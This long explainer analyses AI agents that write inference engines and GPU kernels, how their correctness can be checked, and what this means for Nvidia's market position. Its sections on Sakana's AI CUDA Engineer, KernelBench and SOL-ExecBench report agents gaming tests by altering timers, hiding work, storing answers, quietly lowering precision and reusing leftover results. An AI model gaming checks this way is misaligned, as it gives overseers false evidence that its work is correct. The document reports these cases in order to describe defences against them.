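Some of the speedup on the MacBook came from skipping calculations. The agents made image generation 3.5 times as fast mainly by adapting the code to Apple's chip and storing results that didn't change. They raised that to 6.27 times by skipping one of the model's two calculations in 15 of every 16 steps and reusing an old result, which changes the image slightly. The researchers' accuracy script accepted small differences, but a stricter script would have rejected this method, and the agents would have lost almost half of the final speed.

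### Losing to a search over settings

With Llama-3.1-8B, the agents had no missing feature to exploit, because vLLM already had paged attention, continuous batching and well-tuned kernels for this type of model. The researchers had also set vLLM up for high throughput. After 60 rounds, the agents' software matched vLLM's throughput, came within 5% of its wait for the first token, and beat SGLang's throughput by 5%. At list prices, the run would have cost about $744 in model use and GPU time, and the result was about as fast as vLLM, which is free.

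*InferenceBench* makes the comparison with mature software more systematically. Each agent got an H100, the model Mistral-7B and two hours to set up the fastest server it could. It could install vLLM or another engine, change the settings, write kernels or build everything itself. The researchers gave four goals: a short wait for the first token after a long prompt, fast generation of a long answer, high throughput with up to 64 requests at once, and a balance of all three. The server also had to keep at least 95% of the original model's accuracy on a set of questions.

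Each score is a speedup over a simple PyTorch server. The overall score is the geometric mean of the four scores, which is the fourth root of their product.

| | First token | Later tokens | Throughput | Balance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided search of vLLM's settings | 4.37 | 15.23 | 46.70 | 5.69 | 11.53 |
| Random search of vLLM's settings | 4.21 | 11.34 | 41.81 | 5.42 | 10.20 |
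| Best agent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 3.47 | 12.03 | 33.93 | 3.01 | 8.08 |
| vLLM, default settings | 1.25 | 2.25 | 48.69 | 1.96 | 4.05 |
| SGLang, default settings | 1.22 | 1.77 | 51.12 | 2.14 | 3.92 |

Seven of the 15 agents beat vLLM's default settings overall. On throughput, the measure Infinity used on the H100, all 15 did worse than vLLM or SGLang with default settings.

The guided search is an ordinary optimization program called SMAC. It tries a combination of settings, measures the speed, updates a statistical estimate of which combinations are promising, and tries another. It has no built-in knowledge of language models. It had the same two hours as the agents and could change only the settings that vLLM's documentation lists.

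The agents lost because they tested so little. They sensibly chose vLLM in 169 of 180 runs, but the typical run then tried only one combination of non-default settings, and just 2% of runs tried three or more. When an agent restarted its server, it usually kept the same settings because it was recovering from a crash rather than comparing alternatives. The agents knew about relevant techniques, mentioning smaller number formats in 96% of runs and speculative decoding in 84%. But they often gave up on a technique after one failure, or changed two things at once and then couldn't tell which change had mattered.

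The agents also sometimes ended a run with a worse server than one they had built earlier. Only 117 of the 180 runs ended with a server that ran and passed the checks, and the researchers gave every other run a speedup of 1, meaning no faster than PyTorch. An agent that reaches a speedup of 16 in one run and fails in two others therefore averages 6. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 3.89 overall, but it would have scored 7.77 if the researchers had counted the best working server from each run instead of the last one.

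Part of this was easy to fix with a second prompt. In it, the researchers told agents to measure a baseline first, change one thing at a time, keep a log, and leave 15 minutes at the end for checking, but not which settings to try. With this prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 passed in 11 of 12 runs instead of five, and its overall score rose from 2.25 to 8.61. Extra time helped much less. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 3.37 with two hours and 3.24 with eight, partly because longer runs gave it more chances to break a working server or to cheat.

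VibeServe builds this discipline into its loop by saving every accepted version and separating the Judge from the Implementer. It also had 25 hours for its Llama test instead of two. The two studies therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest: agents can match a mature engine when they have time and a strict procedure, but they often fall short when they work unsupervised for two hours. Newer models may need less supervision, since the strongest models tested in *InferenceBench*, such as GPT-5.5, are no longer the best available.

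Neither study rules out beating vLLM on an H100. When the Tübingen researchers let the search programs use other engines as well, the best throughput was 89 times that of the PyTorch server and 83% higher than vLLM's with default settings. Some of that gain may come from smaller number formats. Still, a customer who hears that Ignition beat vLLM by 34% should first ask what a two-hour search over existing engines would have achieved.

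### One task in four at OpenAI

OpenAI's coding agents also struggle with this kind of work. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how the agents are speeding up its research and where their performance remains uneven. From 1 August to 18 October, the agents succeeded without human intervention in an estimated 25% of tasks that involved writing code for model inference and serving, compared with 79% for monitoring training runs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

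OpenAI's researchers gave agents these jobs during their normal work. A job counts as a success if the agent finished it without help, whether or not the resulting code was fast, so the 25% success rate can't be compared with the speedups in the other tests. The researchers may also give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, which would keep the success rate down.

A low success rate matters less when an agent can try again. VibeServe's first six rounds on the shared-text task all failed the accuracy check, but the run still ended with a much faster engine. If each attempt had an independent 25% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 94% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, though, because an agent that misunderstands a problem will often misunderstand it again. Retrying also requires a test that can reliably identify a successful attempt.

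### Writing single kernels

Writing a kernel is a smaller job than writing an engine, and agents have improved at it quickly. In 2025, leading models beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the kernels in a test called KernelBench, according to *InferenceBench*. Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* that their University of Washington team won three awards in a contest with 245 submissions. Agents wrote the team's kernels, which ran on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and no human wrote or edited any of the kernel code.

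The contest had two modes. Agents worked alone in the automatic mode. In the guided mode, a person could suggest what to try next, often in a single sentence such as "use tensor cores here", and the agents did the rest. For linear attention, the same type of layer that complicated the shared-text case, the Washington team came first in the automatic mode and second in the guided mode. It came third in the automatic mode for DeepSeek's attention method. In both modes, its agents first wrote a correct version in Triton, then translated it into CUDA and used Nvidia's profiler to find what was slowing it down.

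The first-place finish shows that agents can write competitive kernels without supervision, but not that they beat the best human programmers, because the award was for entries in which agents did all the work. The task also suited the agents, because Nvidia's tools are mature, the organizers specified exactly what each kernel had to compute, and the team had a library of notes on GPU programming.

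AMD has tested its own kernel-writing agent, GEAK, by comparing its kernels with the originals. The third version works on whole software projects, because a kernel often depends on several other files. It finds or writes a test, plans a few changes, gives them to agents that work in parallel, and starts the next round from the best result. *GEAK V3* reports average speedups of 3.02 times for 16 kernels in HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, and 2.22 times for 17 Triton kernels.

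For example, GEAK changed how one Triton kernel rounds a number down to a power of two. The kernel multiplies matrices of four-bit numbers that share scale factors, and it needs this rounding to find a scale. The original code calculated a logarithm, rounded it and then calculated an exponential. GEAK's version reads the exponent directly from the bits that store the number. A computer stores 6.5 as 1.625 × 2², so the exponent 2 is in a fixed group of bits. Together with two other changes, this cut the average time from 0.268 to 0.137 milliseconds.

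The largest speedup AMD describes is 14.46 times, for a kernel that sorts laser-scanner points into boxes. In the original, a single thread went through all the points for a box one by one, although GPUs get their speed from running thousands of threads at once. GEAK divided the points among the threads. Most GPU programmers would have made the same change, so the speedup mainly reflects how slow the original was.

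AMD's results from real services show a similar spread. GEAK sped up OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B by 8% to 10% for a submission to MLPerf, an industry speed contest for which companies tune their software carefully. With DeepSeek V4, a better attention kernel raised the whole system's throughput by a factor of 2.1. Speeding up one kernel can have that effect only if the old version took at least 52% of the total time.

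AMD also ran mini-swe, the simple coding agent that GEAK is built on. Mini-swe sped up the HIP kernels by a factor of 2.11 and the Triton kernels by 1.25. GEAK adds a profiler, a searchable collection of optimization documents and a memory of earlier attempts, similar to the tools Infinity describes for Ignition. The comparison suggests that such tools make a real difference, especially in Triton, but that an agent can achieve a good part of the gain without them.

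### Chips with less software

Infinity sells to companies whose chips lack a good inference engine. The closest public evidence comes from SyFI, the University of Washington lab that developed VibeServe. The lab has since tried the system, now called VibeSys, on AMD and Amazon chips.

On Trainium2, an AI chip from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the agents wrote an engine for Qwen3.8-27B, a model that the version of vLLM for AWS's chips didn't support. According to SyFI, throughput rose from 195 to 861 tokens per second, a factor of 4.4. On a machine with 16 of the chips, the agents sped up an engine for a second Qwen model by a factor of 3.1. The first test started from a basic PyTorch version, so the gain shows that agents can find large improvements on a less common chip, but not how their engine compares with what an expert team could write. AWS also publishes a lot of documentation for its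 chips, which a start-up with its first product may not do.

On AMD's MI300A, VibeServe's engine could be properly compared with an existing one, SGLang. The researchers used four of these chips to run a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion weights. SGLang supports AMD chips, but its standard version couldn't run this model on the MI300A because the kernels for the model's four-bit weights existed only for a newer AMD chip. VibeServe's agents first repaired and tuned SGLang, which then reached 961 tokens per second. They also wrote an engine from scratch and raised its speed from 12.8 to 2,242 tokens per second. The test counted only answers whose first token arrived within 10 seconds and whose later tokens took no more than 250 milliseconds each. The second limit is generous, since it allows text to arrive at just four tokens per second.

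The factor of 2.33 over SGLang overstates the advantage of a new engine because the agents spent far less time on SGLang. Kamahori and colleagues reran the comparison with the agents working on SGLang for the same 105 hours, including the time for repairs. SGLang then reached 1,637 tokens per second, and the new engine's lead shrank to 37%.

Even that figure depends partly on luck. The new engine had speculative decoding, which the researchers say improved its performance by 16% to 20%. In the long SGLang run, the agents tried twice to add it and failed, though they had got it working in the shorter run. If they had succeeded again, the new engine's lead would have been 14% to 18%. Each approach had only one long run, so it is hard to say how much of that lead would reappear in a second attempt.

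A further test, on AMD's older MI250, helps explain why a new engine can be faster. After about 25 hours of measurements, the agents' own engine produced 1,375 tokens per second with a smaller Qwen model, compared with 815 for the SGLang version that other agents had tuned. SGLang builds each layer from separate components that also have to work with other models. The agents tuning SGLang could speed up one component at a time, but changing several together was much harder. The agents with their own engine merged dozens of small kernels into about ten per layer, which cut the time for a step with two requests from 27 to 11.5 milliseconds.

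Speculative decoding again made a difference. With one drafted token and a chance a that it passes the large model's check, the gain is:

speedup = (1 + a) / (time for a checking step ÷ time for an ordinary step)

In the new engine, a checking step took 1.25 times as long as an ordinary one, and throughput rose by about 40%, which implies that roughly three in four drafts passed. In SGLang, the agents' checking step took 2.6 times as long as an ordinary step. With one drafted token, a step can produce at most two tokens, so this would have been slower than ordinary decoding even if every draft had passed.

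One drawback of the new engine is that only one group uses its 14,000 lines of code, while the changes to SGLang came to 4,100 lines on top of software that many companies maintain. Kamahori and colleagues didn't measure how hard such an engine is to maintain.

One result suggests that agents may do worse when they have less code to learn from. AMD also tested GEAK on 12 kernels in FlyDSL, a newer AMD language, and the average gain was only 6%. The language model had probably seen far fewer examples of FlyDSL than of HIP or Triton. But the original kernels may also have been close to the chip's limit, leaving little room for improvement. To separate the two explanations, testers using an unfamiliar chip would need to report what share of its theoretical peak performance the kernels reached before and after the agent's work.

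### The same result against different baselines

The same agent-written software can look impressive or disappointing depending on what it is compared with. Each number in the table is the speed of the agents' software divided by the speed of the baseline in brackets, so a number below 1 means the agents' software was slower.

| Agents' result | Easiest baseline | Harder baseline | Hardest baseline |
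|---|---|---|---|
| Large Qwen3.5 model on four MI300As | 175 (agents' first version) | 2.33 (SGLang, briefly tuned) | 1.37 (SGLang, equal time) |
| Code editing on an H100 | 5.95 (plain vLLM) | 2.0 (vLLM with speculative decoding) | – |
| Best agent in *InferenceBench*, overall | 8.1 (PyTorch) | 2.0 (vLLM's default settings) | 0.70 (search of vLLM's settings) |
| Same agent, throughput only | 34 (PyTorch) | 0.70 (vLLM's default settings) | 0.38 (best search over several engines) |

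The numbers in the first column mostly reflect how slow the starting point was. A comparison with an engine's default settings is more useful because many customers never change those defaults. The last column comes closest to measuring what the agents add, since the alternative got similar time and effort.

Speed is also only an indirect measure of financial return. *ServerBench* (2026), a newer benchmark, scores a complete server by comparing the revenue from answers that arrive in time with the server's running cost. This score is closer than speed to how Infinity charges.

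For a chip without a working engine, the hardest baseline for Ignition to beat is another team of agents with the same access to the hardware. VibeServe's code is public, and Kamahori and colleagues put the cost of their MI300A project at about $3,900, including the first round of work on SGLang. A chipmaker could run a similar project for a few weeks before deciding what Ignition is worth.

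## How can anyone tell that generated inference code is correct?

In the Hacker News thread of March 2026, one commenter objected that speed means nothing if nobody checks the output, because anyone could then run Infinity's test model at a billion tokens per second. Infinity's representative replied that the company had tested the engine with MMLU and HellaSwag, two sets of multiple-choice questions. When someone else asked for proof across a much wider range of text, the representative promised broader correctness measures for later engines.

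Another commenter suggested giving both engines the same prompt and checking that they produce exactly the same probabilities, but two correct engines would usually fail this test.

### Why correct engines disagree

Computers round after almost every addition, so a sum can depend on the order of the numbers. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, use the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a common two-byte format. The exact sum is 1.0043, but just above 1, BF16 can only represent numbers in steps of about 0.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so the total rounds up to 1.0078 when 1 is added. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1.

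Each entry in a matrix multiplication is a sum of thousands of products. When the batch is large, there are enough sums to keep every compute unit on the chip busy, so each unit can compute whole sums. When there are only a few requests, some units would be idle, so a fast kernel splits up the sums. It might have four units each add 1,024 of 4,096 products, then add the four subtotals. This changes the rounding, so the same prompt can produce slightly different numbers on a busy server and a quiet one. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, this is the main reason public AI services give varying answers even when the software always picks the most likely token.

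The differences are tiny and usually harmless, because one token is much more likely than the others. But sometimes two are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one setup, but 46.64% and 46.65% on another. Once the two runs pick different words, the rest of their answers can diverge too, because each new word depends on the ones before it.

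Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are right, but a test that requires identical text would fail.

The lab's solution was batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order however many requests the chip is handling. With these, all 1,000 answers were identical, but generation was slower. In a test with Qwen3-8B on one GPU, vLLM took 42 seconds with them instead of 26 to generate 1,000 short answers, although the lab had not optimized the kernels much. That slowdown is larger than the 34% lead Infinity reports over vLLM. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible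 RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang adopted the same approach.

Batch-invariant kernels don't remove differences caused by the hardware. If an engine splits a matrix over four chips instead of two, the chips add up different subtotals. Different types of chip can also group and round numbers differently. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-weight model on 12 setups, combining two types of Nvidia GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. In BF16, more than 90% of the answers to a set of maths problems differed somewhere between setups. With four-byte numbers, only 2.2% did, but they take about twice as much memory and time as BF16. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) is a more recent attempt to deal with differences between GPU types.

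Comparing Corsair with an H100 raises all of these problems at once, because the chip, the way the model is split and the number format all differ.

### What each test can miss

Since an exact match is usually too much to ask, testers combine several weaker checks.

| Test | Finds | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bit-for-bit comparison with a reference | any difference at all, including harmless ones | mistakes in the reference itself |
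| Comparison of token probabilities | wrong arithmetic, even if the model still picks the same token | faults in sampling, or faults that occur only with many users |
| Question sets | serious damage to the model | rare faults, and faults late in a long answer |
| Long generated answers | errors that build up over thousands of tokens | small losses of quality |
| Memory checks | data that the program overwrites or reads from the wrong place | wrong arithmetic on the right data |

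Infinity's two question sets can show that an engine isn't badly broken. MMLU consists of exam questions from dozens of subjects, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most plausible ending to a short passage. Testers often score both by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, which takes a prefill and almost no decoding. If Infinity did this, its engine could have lost part of the KV cache after 2,000 tokens and still scored well.

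Rare faults are hard to detect from a benchmark score. Suppose an engine ruins one answer in 500, and the model normally gets 75% of four-choice questions right. On the ruined questions it would be guessing and get 25% right, so its score would fall by only 0.1 percentage points, which harmless rounding differences could also cause. But a service that gives a million answers a day would send out 2,000 ruined ones.

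Comparing token probabilities is more sensitive. The tester feeds a fixed text to both engines one token at a time and compares their predictions at each step. Because the text is fixed, a near-tie can't send the two engines down different paths. A standard measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p / q)

Here p is a token's probability in the reference engine and q is its probability in the new one. If both engines give every token the same probability, the divergence is zero. For the two setups that chose different tokens, "know" and "have", it is about 0.002. Suppose a bug instead gave "have" 80%, "know" 10% and everything else 10%. The divergence would then be about 0.5, more than 200 times as large. In both cases the most likely token changes from "know" to "have", so checking only the chosen token wouldn't distinguish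 the bug from rounding.

Long answers test more of the engine, but their scores are noisy. *NInfer* is an open-source engine that, like Infinity's, supports only a few models on one type of chip. Its developers measure speed in runs of 8,192 tokens per request. Speed measurements don't show whether the tokens make sense, so the developers also publish exam scores. They ran the exams through the same interface that users call, with speculative decoding on, so the exams tested much of the software that users depend on.

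A single exam can settle little. *NInfer*'s developers tested two versions of Qwen3.6-27B with weights in different compact formats, giving each version one attempt at each problem. The first solved 28 of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME, an American maths contest, and the second solved 26. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, the first did worse, with 167 correct answers to the second's 172. With a true success rate of 90%, luck alone typically moves a 30-problem score by five or six percentage points, so a two-problem gap is almost no evidence of which version is better. Variation that large could easily mask a subtle fault in a kernel.

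### Infinity's checking tools

Nixon mentioned "bit-for-bit" checkers to SiliconANGLE, but Infinity hasn't said what they compare the results with. An H100 would be a poor reference for Corsair because the two chips round differently. A slow program that imitates Corsair's arithmetic would work better. Even then, a correct kernel could fail the check if Ignition changed the order of its additions and nobody updated the reference to match.

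Exact checks are easier for steps that only move data, such as copying a block of the KV cache. They may also work better on Corsair than on a GPU, because Corsair's block floating point stores each group of numbers as integers with a shared scale. Adding integers gives the same total in any order as long as the total fits, so rounding differences would arise mainly when the chip combines groups with different scales.

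Infinity also has a detector for overwritten memory. A common way to build one is to put a known pattern on either side of a block of memory and check that the pattern is unchanged after the kernel has run. This catches a kernel that writes just outside the block, but misses one that jumps over the pattern and damages another block.

MemoryScope's companion checker, called the Graph and Memory Sanitizer in Infinity's August release on Barchart, could catch some of those cases. It works without running the program, so it can check steps that a test run might never reach. But if it relies on a description of which memory each kernel uses, it could miss a kernel that calculates an address wrongly and writes somewhere else.

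Another exact check is to run the same kernel twice on the same input, which should normally give identical bits. Wafer, a start-up that tests AI-written kernels on AMD chips, caught a faulty kernel this way. The kernel read past the end of its fast on-chip memory and picked up data that changed from run to run. A test that allowed small differences might have missed the fault. Repeating the run doesn't catch a kernel that makes the same mistake every time.

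These tools suit the kinds of bugs Infinity is likely to meet on a new chip, but they don't replace accuracy results for whole models. The August release includes no accuracy scores for Qwen3, Qwen3.5 or Gemma4 on Corsair.

### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

An agent can also pass a test by exploiting a flaw in it, which researchers call reward hacking. If the agent's reward depends on speed, its loop will keep any change that improves the score, even one that avoids doing the work.

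The best-known case with kernels is from February 2025, when language models were much weaker than they are now. Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, announced an "AI CUDA Engineer" that translated PyTorch code into CUDA kernels. Over many rounds, the system kept the fastest kernels and combined ideas from them. Sakana said the resulting kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as common PyTorch operations (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). The company had already thrown out some early results because the system had reused answers from a previous PyTorch run.

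A Twitter user then examined some of the published kernels and found that the system had discovered a flaw in how the test program used memory, which let kernels avoid the correctness check in some cases. Import AI (2025) wrote that the system had "essentially marked its own homework". By 24 February, Sakana had confirmed the flaw, apologized and promised to revise its paper.

Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a trick of this kind. The Stanford lab maintains KernelBench, the set of tasks that Sakana used. A test program runs the original PyTorch code, which leaves the correct answer in memory. It then runs the new kernel, which reserves space for its output, gets the same memory and does nothing else. The test program finds the correct answer there and records a very short running time.

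In their revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (September 2025), Lange, Sun and colleagues reported that their system made the code in KernelBench's first 200 tasks 3.13 times as fast on average. The average fell to 1.49 times when they left out flawed tasks.

In one of the flawed tasks, the code had to apply a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into proportions that add up to 1. The list contained only one number, so the proportion was always 1. The system's kernel used the constant 1 instead of calculating it and ran 124 times as fast as the original. Its output was correct, but the speedup would be useless in a real model.

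In another task, the code had to multiply by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. The original code multiplied by all the zeros. The new kernel skipped them and was 51 times as fast. That improvement is real, but most programmers would have made it, so it is little evidence of how well the system can speed up well-written code.

### Protecting the test from the agent

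Agents still exploit tests. In *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark that compares kernels with the limits of the hardware, automatic checks rejected 589 agent submissions, or 14.5% of the total, according to *SOL-ExecBench* (2026). Four methods accounted for most of them:

| Method | What the submission does | Number rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | calculates with smaller numbers than the task requires and converts the result back | 259 |
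| Altered timer | replaces the function that measures the running time | 134 |
| Hidden work | runs the calculation in a separate queue that the timer doesn't watch | 100 |
| Stored answers | saves correct results during the accuracy check and returns them during the speed test | 67 |

Lower precision is the hardest of these to judge. An inference engine may use lower-precision numbers if the customer agrees, as Infinity did openly in its vLLM test. An agent is cheating if it lowers precision against its instructions and hides the change by converting the result.

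Testers can prevent some of the other tricks by blocking the agent's access to their tools. In *RealisticTritonBench* (2026), the programs that measure time and accuracy run in separate processes, so a kernel can't alter them. The kernel also has to work inside a complete inference engine, where an empty one would ruin the model's answers. The same problem exists on other chips. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, rejects runs in which a submission has interfered with the timing or profiling functions.

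Testing with unseen inputs helps catch kernels that work only on the test's own inputs. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) describes kernels that pass on the matrix sizes in a benchmark but silently fail on others, and recommends testing sizes that the agent hasn't seen. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) uses hidden tests with four kinds of random input. For an inference engine, the equivalent would be testing with prompts of unusual lengths, batches that change size, and users who cancel halfway through an answer.

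A simple calculation can expose the most extreme cheating. Scaling Intelligence Lab points out that multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in BF16 on an H100 takes at least 0.138 milliseconds, even if every arithmetic unit is busy. A kernel that reports a shorter time can't be doing the full calculation. Similarly, an H100 can't generate more than about 120,000 tokens per second with Qwen3-8B and one-byte numbers, which would rule out the commenter's billion. But an engine that skipped one of the model's 36 layers would be only about 3% faster and would pass this check.

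Another language model can read the code and look for tricks, as VibeServe's Judge does from a fresh context. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) combines such a judge with a program that traces which parts of the code can run. This helps catch submissions that define a new kernel but never use it.

AI judges also make mistakes. Lange and colleagues tuned separate AI verifiers for three kinds of error, using 30 kernels for each. The verifier for numerical errors was right 73% of the time, compared with 80% for memory errors and 82% for code that wouldn't compile. The researchers saved time by using the verifiers to choose which kernels to test on a GPU, but didn't rely on them for the final decision. VibeServe bases its final decision on the user's accuracy script, and Kamahori and colleagues call full verification of an inference engine an open problem.

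The same concern applies to Infinity's tools. Ignition builds them, so it may have written some of the checkers for its own kernels. Infinity could test those checkers by planting known faults, such as a wrong sign in one kernel or a KV cache block swapped between two users, and counting how many the checkers catch. Scaling Intelligence Lab also recommends that people carefully inspect any high-scoring output, because models find new exploits after researchers fix the old ones. A programmer can inspect one short kernel in an afternoon, but a complete inference engine takes far longer to read, and Ignition can rewrite it overnight.

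## Could this weaken Nvidia's advantage, and who else is trying?

Fast, correct code for a rival chip would match only part of what Nvidia offers. CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, helps sell its chips, but customers also buy its networking products, and few other chipmakers could deliver as many accelerators. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. According to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), 93% of that came from data centres, and Nvidia expects about $130 billion in the following quarter.

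### What an agent could copy

Kernels are the easiest part of Nvidia's advantage to copy, because a program can run and time each one. Infinity's work on Corsair and VibeServe's results on AMD and Amazon chips suggest that agents can write usable kernels for chips that have less software than Nvidia's. Chipmakers may not need kernel libraries as large as Nvidia's. Engineers built those libraries because a good kernel took a long time to write, so each one had to serve many models. If an agent can write one in hours, a chipmaker can generate new kernels for each model.

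Generated kernels lack a history of use, though, so the first customer for a new one has to find its faults alone. When thousands of companies run the same Nvidia kernel, one of them will probably hit a rare fault and report it, and everyone gets the fix.

Agents can also write debuggers and profilers, as Infinity says Ignition did for Corsair. But a detailed profiler needs counters built into the chip to record things like how often a core waits for data. If the designers left those out, the profiler can only estimate such figures.

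Nvidia also benefits from the number of people who know its platform. The Next Web points out that the main AI frameworks sit on top of CUDA, so a program written in Python runs on Nvidia hardware by default. Most AI developers therefore never write a kernel. Those who do are scarce and expensive, and an agent could do much of their work. But language models learned to write kernels largely from code for Nvidia chips, so Nvidia keeps some of its advantage even when agents write the kernels.

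Researchers keep adding to that head start. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts how often AI papers mention different chips and finds that Nvidia "remains the default". New methods will often appear first as code for Nvidia's GPUs.

The value of supporting a new model depends on how soon the software is ready. Suppose a popular model is heavily used for six months before a better one replaces it. A chip that gets working software after three months misses half of that period. One that gets it after ten days, the time Infinity reports for three models on Corsair, misses less than 6%. An agent could therefore eliminate most of the delay, but to have software ready on the first day, a chipmaker needs details of the model before its release. Nvidia may soon be better placed to get those details. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*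 (2026), a summary of a regulatory filing, mentions an agreement to buy Hugging Face, which runs the best-known site for downloadable models.

### What would still be missing

Training is harder to support than inference because the software has to run the model backwards as well as forwards to work out how to change each weight. It also has to keep thousands of chips synchronized for weeks. Infinity has published only inference results, and Corsair is an inference chip. A cloud company can rent a GPU to one customer for training and to the next for inference, which makes it a safer purchase than a chip that can do only one.

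Training and inference overlap more than they used to. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, and the training program then makes the good ones more likely. An inference chip could generate those answers. But Deloitte expects large GPUs to remain the usual choice for this mixed work.

An agent can write code that moves data between chips, but the chips still need switches and cables to connect them. Nvidia became the largest seller of Ethernet switches for data centres in the first quarter of 2026, according to IDC (2026). Its revenue from them almost tripled in a year to $2.1 billion. Its share of that market was only 21.5%, so customers have more alternatives for Ethernet than for accelerators. These figures don't include NVLink, Nvidia's faster link between chips.

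Software also can't increase the supply of chips. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the latest quarter, according to secwatch.observer. Its revenue and gross margin imply that the goods it sold that quarter cost about $29 billion, so the commitments equal more than three years of production at the current rate. Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), a Chinese article on Nvidia's competitors, says Nvidia's long relationship with TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, secures capacity on the most advanced production lines. A small chipmaker could have excellent software and still wait a long time for chips.

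Chip shortages also create an opening for rivals, because customers who can't get enough GPUs may accept chips with worse software. Huxiu reports that the largest cloud companies are expanding their data centres faster than chip supply is growing, which almost forces them to look for alternatives.

### Where Infinity's market figures come from

In its July release on Barchart, Infinity puts Nvidia's share of data-centre accelerators at about 80%. It also says inference is on track to make up two-thirds of AI computing spending in 2026.

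The first figure is close to the 81% estimate for 2026 by IDC, a market research firm, cited in SentiSense's *Nvidia Dominates AI Chip Markets Amid Rising Demand*. Other estimates there range from roughly 70% to 86%, depending on whether analysts measure revenue or units and what they count as an accelerator. Huxiu gives about 90%, but according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026), Nvidia supplies about three-fifths of AI computing power.

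Prices explain much of the difference between Nvidia's share of sales and its share of computing power. According to Huxiu, Nvidia earns a 75% profit margin on its high-end accelerators, about 20 points more than its nearest competitor. If a unit of computing power costs every company $1 to make, Nvidia would sell it for $4 and a rival with a 55% margin would sell it for $2.22. If Nvidia sold 60 units and such rivals sold 40, Nvidia would have 60% of the computing power but 73% of the revenue.

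Chips that companies design for their own use probably account for some of the rest, since market estimates don't all count them the same way. Epoch AI, a research group, found that Google had more AI computing power at the end of 2025 than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, mainly because of its own chips, called TPUs. Such comparisons are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* adds up the chips' theoretical peak performance, so it doesn't measure how well software uses them, and most of its uncertainty ranges span a factor of two.

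If the three-fifths figure is right, about 40% of AI computing power already comes from other companies' chips, so people have already written software for those chips without Infinity's help. Companies with large engineering teams, such as Google and Amazon, did much of that work.

Politics also affects Nvidia's position in China. Chinese companies sold about 41% of the accelerator cards shipped there in 2025, compared with 55% for Nvidia, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. US export controls limit what Nvidia can sell in the country, and the company assumes no revenue there from data-centre computing in its forecast for the current quarter. Because of these controls, Nvidia's loss of the Chinese market is weak evidence of how good CUDA is.

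The two-thirds figure probably comes from Deloitte, which predicted that inference would account for roughly two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026, up from a third in 2023 and half in 2025. Deloitte's figure is for the amount of computing, while Infinity's release refers to spending. These shares can differ because the same amount of computing can cost more on one chip than on another.

Deloitte's source for its numbers is *Scaling AI without breaking the grid*, a 2025 World Economic Forum article by Rodrigo Liang, chief executive of the chipmaker SambaNova. Liang wrote that training outweighed inference by about two to one in 2023, and that many people expected the two to be roughly equal in 2025. He expected inference to pull ahead in 2026 but didn't say by how much. Deloitte may just have extended the trend. The number in Infinity's release therefore seems to be based on a forecast by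 the head of a company that sells inference hardware.

In a more recent estimate based on spending, Gartner (2026) expects customers to spend $23.3 billion on inference and $19 billion on training in 2026. That makes inference 55% of the total, and Gartner expects 59% in 2027. But the estimate covers only AI infrastructure rented from cloud companies. The 2026 total of $42.3 billion is less than half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in a single quarter, so the estimate can't establish inference's share of spending across the whole industry.

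Inference can grow without reducing demand for Nvidia's chips. Deloitte forecast 2026 sales of at least $50 billion for chips optimized for inference and $200 billion or more for expensive general-purpose chips. It expected most of the computing to take place on the general-purpose chips. In June, *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026) reported that Nvidia's dominance was spreading from training into inference.

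### How cheaper kernels could help rivals

A buyer cares about the speed that software gets out of a chip and what the chip costs. A simple way to compare two accelerators is:

effective cost = price / share of theoretical speed reached

Suppose an Nvidia GPU costs $30,000, about what Huxiu gives for a high-end model, and a rival chip with the same theoretical speed costs $20,000. The rival looks cheaper, but its software reaches only 30% of that speed, compared with 60% on the GPU:

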